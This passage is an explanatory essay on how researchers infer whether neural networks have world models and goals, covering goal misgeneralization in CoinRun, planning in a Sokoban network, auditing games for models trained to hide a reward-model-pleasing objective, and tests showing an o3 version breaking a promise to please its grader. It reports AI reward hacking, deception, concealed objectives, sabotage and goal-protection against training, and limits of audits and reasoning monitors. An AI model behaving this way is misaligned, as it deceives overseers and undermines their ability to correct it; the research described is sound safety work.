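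The second view is more reasonable if understanding comes in degrees, as it does in the working definition. The Othello network that could learn to count discs from an incomplete board had some understanding of the game, and the taxi network that handled detours had more understanding of Manhattan than the one that didn't. But comparing the networks with people can also lead us to excuse too many of their failures. A commuter who meets one closed road will nearly always still get to work. A chess player who makes an illegal move can usually see why it was illegal once someone points it out, and none of these experiments tested whether a network could do the same.

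It's also unclear which human performance is the right comparison. The commuter can see street signs, but the taxi network has only a list of turns, so it's more like a blindfolded passenger who hears the driver announce each one. Perhaps such a passenger would also get lost after one detour. Of the experiments described here, only the one with stories tested people on the same task as the models, and the larger models did better than the people.

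### Do the results apply to current models?

The networks that learned about taxis, orbits, Othello and chess had between about 25 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on only one kind of sequence. Unlike current chatbots, none was trained on guidebooks or physics textbooks. Their particular failures are therefore weak evidence about chatbots. But the stacking game shows that a high score for next steps doesn't establish that a model has a coherent world model, however large it is.

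In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several general language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. It scored only 0.21 on compression, the measure of this consistency, and the best model scored 0.53. A year later, Vafa's team gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models' guesses for the rest were mostly poor. Newton's law was in the training data of all three, so they had failed to recognise where it applied.

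Those models are now old. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could predict the next state of a text-based science game with 73% accuracy after seeing three examples, and that smaller models trained directly on such games reached about 98%. But these scores are for single steps, and the stacking game shows how misleading such scores can be. *World Agent* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model has to keep a simulated world running and carry the consequences of each event forward. All eight models scored lower as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and all were weakest at checking what caused what.

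The closest recent counterpart to the compression test concerns probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether seven models agree with themselves when they reach the same answer by two routes. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that a news source is careful. It also thinks that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it isn't. It should then give the report a probability of

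0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. The answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were more contradictory, and rewording the questions didn't remove the contradictions. For every model, less consistent answers also tended to be less accurate.

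So the best current models can be highly coherent, at least on short problems of this kind. This doesn't show that they would pass the taxi tests, which involve thousands of states and long histories.

### How much a detour is worth as evidence

The taxi results allow a rough estimate of how much we can learn about a network's map from its ordinary behaviour. Assume that the network trained on random walks is typical of networks with a good map, and that the one trained on shortest routes is typical of networks with a bad one. Without detours, both kinds produce legal routes 99% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If your credence that a new network has a good map starts at 0.3, it should still be 0.3 after you watch a thousand successful trips.

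With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the figures are 99% and 69%, so each successful trip has a likelihood ratio of about 1.43. If the trips are independent, ten successes in a row have a ratio of about 37 and should raise your credence from 0.3 to 0.94. One failure has a ratio of 0.01/0.31, or about 1/31, and should lower your credence from 0.3 to about 0.01.

Researchers can test whether a network has a coherent world model without explaining its internals, because the detours and both Myhill-Nerode tests use only its outputs. Opacity is therefore less of an obstacle than it first seems, if they know the true map and can choose difficult cases. Knowing something about the mechanism helps them choose those cases, as when Tang and colleagues used the removal tag to predict new failures.

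Behaviour can also conceal ability. OLMo 2 language models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions did badly when Drożdż and Heilbron asked them where an object in a story was, yet they usually gave the correct continuation of the story a higher probability than the incorrect one. Training them to follow instructions improved their answers to direct questions by up to 52 percentage points, but it didn't make them better at choosing between continuations. Apparently, the models could already track the objects and only lacked practice at answering questions.

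## Judging whether a system has goals

Vafa and colleagues could test the taxi networks against the true map of Manhattan. Researchers have no comparable reference for a system's goals. If a model says the key is in the basket when it's in the box, it has made a mistake. But if a program playing a video game runs past a coin, it may have failed to reach its goal, or the coin may never have been its goal.

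In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward. The only reward was for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained network played well, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

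Counting coins could have hidden that the network wasn't pursuing them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar network that still got the coin in 59% of levels after the researchers had moved it, mostly because the coin happened to be in its path. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the network's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the small difference.

Suppose you start with a credence of 0.5 each that a network seeks the coin and that it seeks the end of the level. While the coin is at the end, both goals predict success equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a million successes should leave your credence at 0.5. Suppose you then move the coin to a place where a coin-seeker would get it 95% of the time and an end-seeker 55% of the time. If the network misses the coin once, the ratio is 0.05/0.45, or 1/9, and your credence that it seeks the coin should fall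 to 0.1.

The reward doesn't show which goal a network has learned either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere. Both kinds of network were rewarded only for coins, but they learned to pursue different things. In Langosco's version, touching the coin also ended the level, so a network that always goes for the coin might be trying to finish the level. Testing this would require levels that continue after the coin. Each test can distinguish only between goals that somebody thought of, and some goals lead to different behavior only in situations that nobody can safely stage, such as one in which a model could do serious damage unobserved.

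### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

You can always invent a goal that fits what a system does. You could say, for example, that a rock's goal is to stay where it is. So a useful measure of whether a system has goals must test whether assuming a goal helps predict its behavior.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on Dennett's intentional stance. They compare the system with an imaginary agent that pursues a certain outcome with some degree of skill but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The system counts as goal-directed towards that outcome to the extent that the imaginary agent's behaviour predicts the system's choices better than random guessing.

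A utility function U gives each outcome a number for how good it is. If there is one decision to make, the imaginary agent chooses action a with probability

p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all the available actions)

where U(a) is the utility to expect from a. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

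MEG = the maximum, over all values of β, of the average of [log p(a) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, the logarithms are natural, and the average is over what the system does. If the system makes several decisions, you add the terms for each decision.

In the example that MacDermott and colleagues use, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β makes the imaginary agent do so 80% of the time too, and the score is

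0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that ignored it would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure reflects only how unlikely the system's success or failure is to be an accident.

We can calculate this without looking inside the mouse, but we need to know what other behaviour would have led to. The measure also accounts for how easy a goal is to reach, which a simple success rate does not. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a target area larger, so that more ways of moving around would reach it. An agent that always moved optimally got a lower score for reaching the larger area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

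But MEG can't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level in the original CoinRun levels, where doing one meant doing the other. The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure. If goals about the system's own actions are allowed, anything that behaves predictably, like the rock, gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A system may also score low only because nobody measured the outcome it pursues. They suggest that working out a network's algorithm might help researchers learn which outcomes it pursues and whether it would still pursue them in new situations.

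### Plans inside a network

Researchers have found plans inside at least one network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The character can't pull the boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network's designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching ahead.

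Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square of the board: from which direction, if any, the character would next step onto it, and in which direction, if any, it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets before the character had moved along them.

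The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes the network seemed to start on an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one. When the researchers made the character stand still for five steps at the start, the plans became more accurate.

They then tried to change the plans. They built 200 levels in which the character could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. In each level, they altered the activations to mark the short way as unused and to point the first step towards the long way. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle the long way:

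| What they redirected | Success, by layer altered | Success with random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The character's path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's route | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

So the network uses these plans. This is better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun network's success, because the boxes still reached the targets after the researchers changed the route. The working definition of a goal requires this kind of flexibility, but the researchers had pointed the network towards an alternative route, so it didn't have to find one entirely by itself.

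The plans that Bush and colleagues decoded don't show why the network wants the boxes on the targets, or whether "wants" is the right word. It might be pursuing that arrangement or the reward that came with it in training, and the decoded plans would be the same either way.

Lindsey and colleagues found a much shorter plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the 2025 study that also covered the preeclampsia case. They asked the model to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended with "green".

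This shows that a system trained to predict the next word can look further ahead than the next word. Switching from "rabbit" to "habit" also looks like finding another way to the same outcome, a rhyme. If that is a goal, the user supplied it and it lasted only until the end of the line. People who ask whether a chatbot wants anything usually mean a goal that lasts from one conversation to another and might conflict with what the user asked for, and we can learn very little about such goals from a couplet.

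### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A system might also have a reason to conceal its goal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find such a goal. One group trained a model to have a secret objective, and four teams that didn't know the objective tried to discover it.

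The objective concerned *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The trainers gave the model invented research about odd biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to deny doing so.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, public version built using the model Llama 3.3 70B. To tell an objective from a collection of habits, the trainers did the equivalent of moving the coin. They held back five of the preferences, so that the model read about them but never practised exploiting them. The model exploited those five as well. A habit of adding chocolate wouldn't make a model recommend films, but a general aim of pleasing reward models would make it do both.

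Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. That team also couldn't access the model's weights and could only converse with it. Because there was only one such team, we can't tell from the experiment which kind of access mattered more, or whether the other teams were simply better or luckier.

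Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which can play the game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea. When many investigators worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were important to its success. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigator, which may have inflated its results.

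The public replication supports the same conclusion but is less conclusive. The researchers got almost no confessions from the finished model, either through automated questioning or through tricks such as making it write the user's next message. Inside the model, they found a feature that was active when the model exploited several quite different preferences. In the unmodified Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers didn't ask anyone to find the objective without already knowing it, so we can't tell whether an investigator would have recognised what the feature meant.

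Testing a model's behaviour can reveal more than examining its internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some were more like habits than goals, such as growing steadily more cheerful, while others were more purposeful, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The rate rose to 58% when a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. None of the tools for examining the models' internals did as well.

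One problem was that investigators didn't know how to interpret the internal evidence. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the tools found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) identifies another problem. A model that refuses to discuss its secret may not need to represent it while refusing, in which case the tools would have nothing to find. A model might likewise not represent a hidden goal in conversations where the goal has no effect.

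Whether a model hides its goals matters a great deal. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI investigator identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

These results allow a rough estimate of what a clean audit is worth. Suppose your credence that a model has a hidden objective is 0.1, and that the audit never reports an objective that isn't there. If it finds real ones 58% of the time, a clean result should lower your credence to

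(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.04

In *AuditBench*, the average success rate for the hardest type of model to audit was 22%. At that rate, a clean result lowers your credence only to 0.08.

Lack of access therefore seriously limits what we can infer about goals, but it isn't the same as lack of an explanation. The winning teams in the original experiment never explained how the model wrote a recipe. They used the training data to identify what goal the model might have learned, which they could then check.

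### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate two particular goals without explaining the network. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's work. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the two agree. The researchers made them disagree:

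1. They took two copies of a model and trained the first on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In these, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code, say, while users prefer single ones.
2. They trained the second copy on similar documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

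If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure is

Δ = logit R(first copy) − logit R(second copy), where logit R = log(R/(1 − R))

Δ is positive when the model's behavior matches the grader's preference and negative when it matches the users'. Using the logit keeps the measure from shrinking when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models can tell that this is a test. One model noticed the stated conflict between grader and users and chose the users' style because it thought the conflict was a trap. The researchers also needed two opposed preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must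 want it too.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on programming tests. In one, changing the beliefs shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training. In the other, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

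The most important results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it couldn't finish the work without it. The copies had learned either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share that broke the promise, with Δ worked out from those figures:

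| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, its preference for the grader's style over everyone else's also grew during training, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

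This is good evidence that the late version steers towards the grader's approval, because the rival goals would have led to opposite behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish these while a grader is present. The trend also comes from one training run of one model, and the method assumes that the invented documents changed only the model's beliefs. Finding no effect in a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its beliefs.

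The researchers needed permission to train copies of o3, but not an explanation of how it writes code or what leads it to break a promise. Someone who can only chat with a model doesn't have such permission.

### Is a model's written reasoning evidence of its goals?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions motives. Before breaking its promise, one late copy of o3 wrote that the grader ran tests on the code, so it would make the promise and use the tool anyway. It called this "explicit deception". This was very probably its reason for breaking the promise, particularly since copies with the opposite belief about the grader rarely did so.

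A model's written reasoning can also reveal a motive that its behaviour hides. Another model chose the users' preference over the grader's, but wrote that it did so because graders would reward that choice. The decision alone would have looked like loyalty to users.

OpenAI says its models' reasoning is generally easy to interpret and monitor now, but warns that this may not last. But a model can have a motive that it doesn't write down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of cases and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of cases, they aimed their final action at the grader without mentioning graders in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic found internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither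 the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

A model's reasoning can be confusing as well as incomplete. A 2026 OpenAI article on "metagaming" describes such elaborate reasoning about tests and graders that researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was being evaluated. If we can't tell what a model believes about its situation, it is hard to infer its goals from its behavior.

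A model that reasons about its own training is even harder to interpret. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later versions, and sometimes describe those versions as their future selves. A model might reason like this to protect goals it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

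If a model acts on such reasoning, that is evidence that it has an aim beyond its current task. But the reasoning fits at least two aims. The model may care about the goals it is protecting, or it may protect them only because it cares about doing what its developers want. These aims lead to different behavior if the developers change their minds, just as aiming for the coin and aiming for the end of the level do when someone moves the coin. Researchers could use Højmark's method to distinguish them, by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the developers now want and seeing which goals each copy protects.

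The reasoning may also have little influence on what the model does. The same post distinguishes knowing an action's consequences from giving them weight when choosing. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems resisting training might write a convincing paragraph about such resistance and then act as it would have otherwise. The test is whether the model's actions change when its beliefs about the consequences change.

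### Withholding judgement and taking precautions

We may still not know whether a particular model has a goal its developers didn't intend. Some people conclude that we shouldn't attribute such a goal to the model until someone finds positive evidence of it, while others think we should act as if the goal might be there, because nobody can rule it out.

These answers don't really compete, because one is about what to believe and the other is about what to do. Suppose your credence is 0.02 that a model would sabotage a project if it had the chance, and the sabotage would cost £1 million. Checking the model's work would cost £5,000 and prevent half of the expected damage. The check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × £1,000,000 = £10,000 on average, so it's worth paying for. Abandoning the model would prevent all of the damage and save £20,000 on average, but it isn't worth doing if it costs £50,000. You can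 order the check and still think it very unlikely that the model has any such goal.

People who favour withholding judgement are right that "we can't exclude it" is not enough to justify a precaution. Nobody can completely rule out that a model wants to sabotage a project, or that it wants the project to succeed so badly that it will hide every problem. Deciding whether a precaution is justified requires estimating how probable such a goal is, and our inability to explain the model barely raises that probability, since we can't explain any large network. They can also argue that a false accusation does harm, including the loss of useful work the model would have done.

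People who favour caution can reply that it's unreasonable to wait for clear evidence of a goal that might include hiding the evidence. The audits support this reply, since a clean result sometimes lowers the credence that a system has such a goal only from 0.1 to 0.08. The harm from such a goal might also be impossible to undo, while an unnecessary check can be dropped later. This seems a good reason to take precautions that require little effort even when the credence is low, but not to raise the credence.

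Precautions can also fail if they assume the wrong goal. If a model broke a promise because it misunderstood its instructions, further training against breaking promises may solve the problem. But Højmark and colleagues warn that if it broke the promise to please a grader, the same training may only teach it which promises graders check. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes investigations into why models had cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed. The investigators wanted to know the reason before deciding whether the behaviour called for serious action or was a false alarm, and they treat reading the model's written reasoning as a key first step.

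Some precautions don't depend on whether a system has goals. Requiring a person to approve payments above a certain size limits the damage from a model that aims to steal, one that aims to please a grader, and one that has no goals but misplaces a decimal point.
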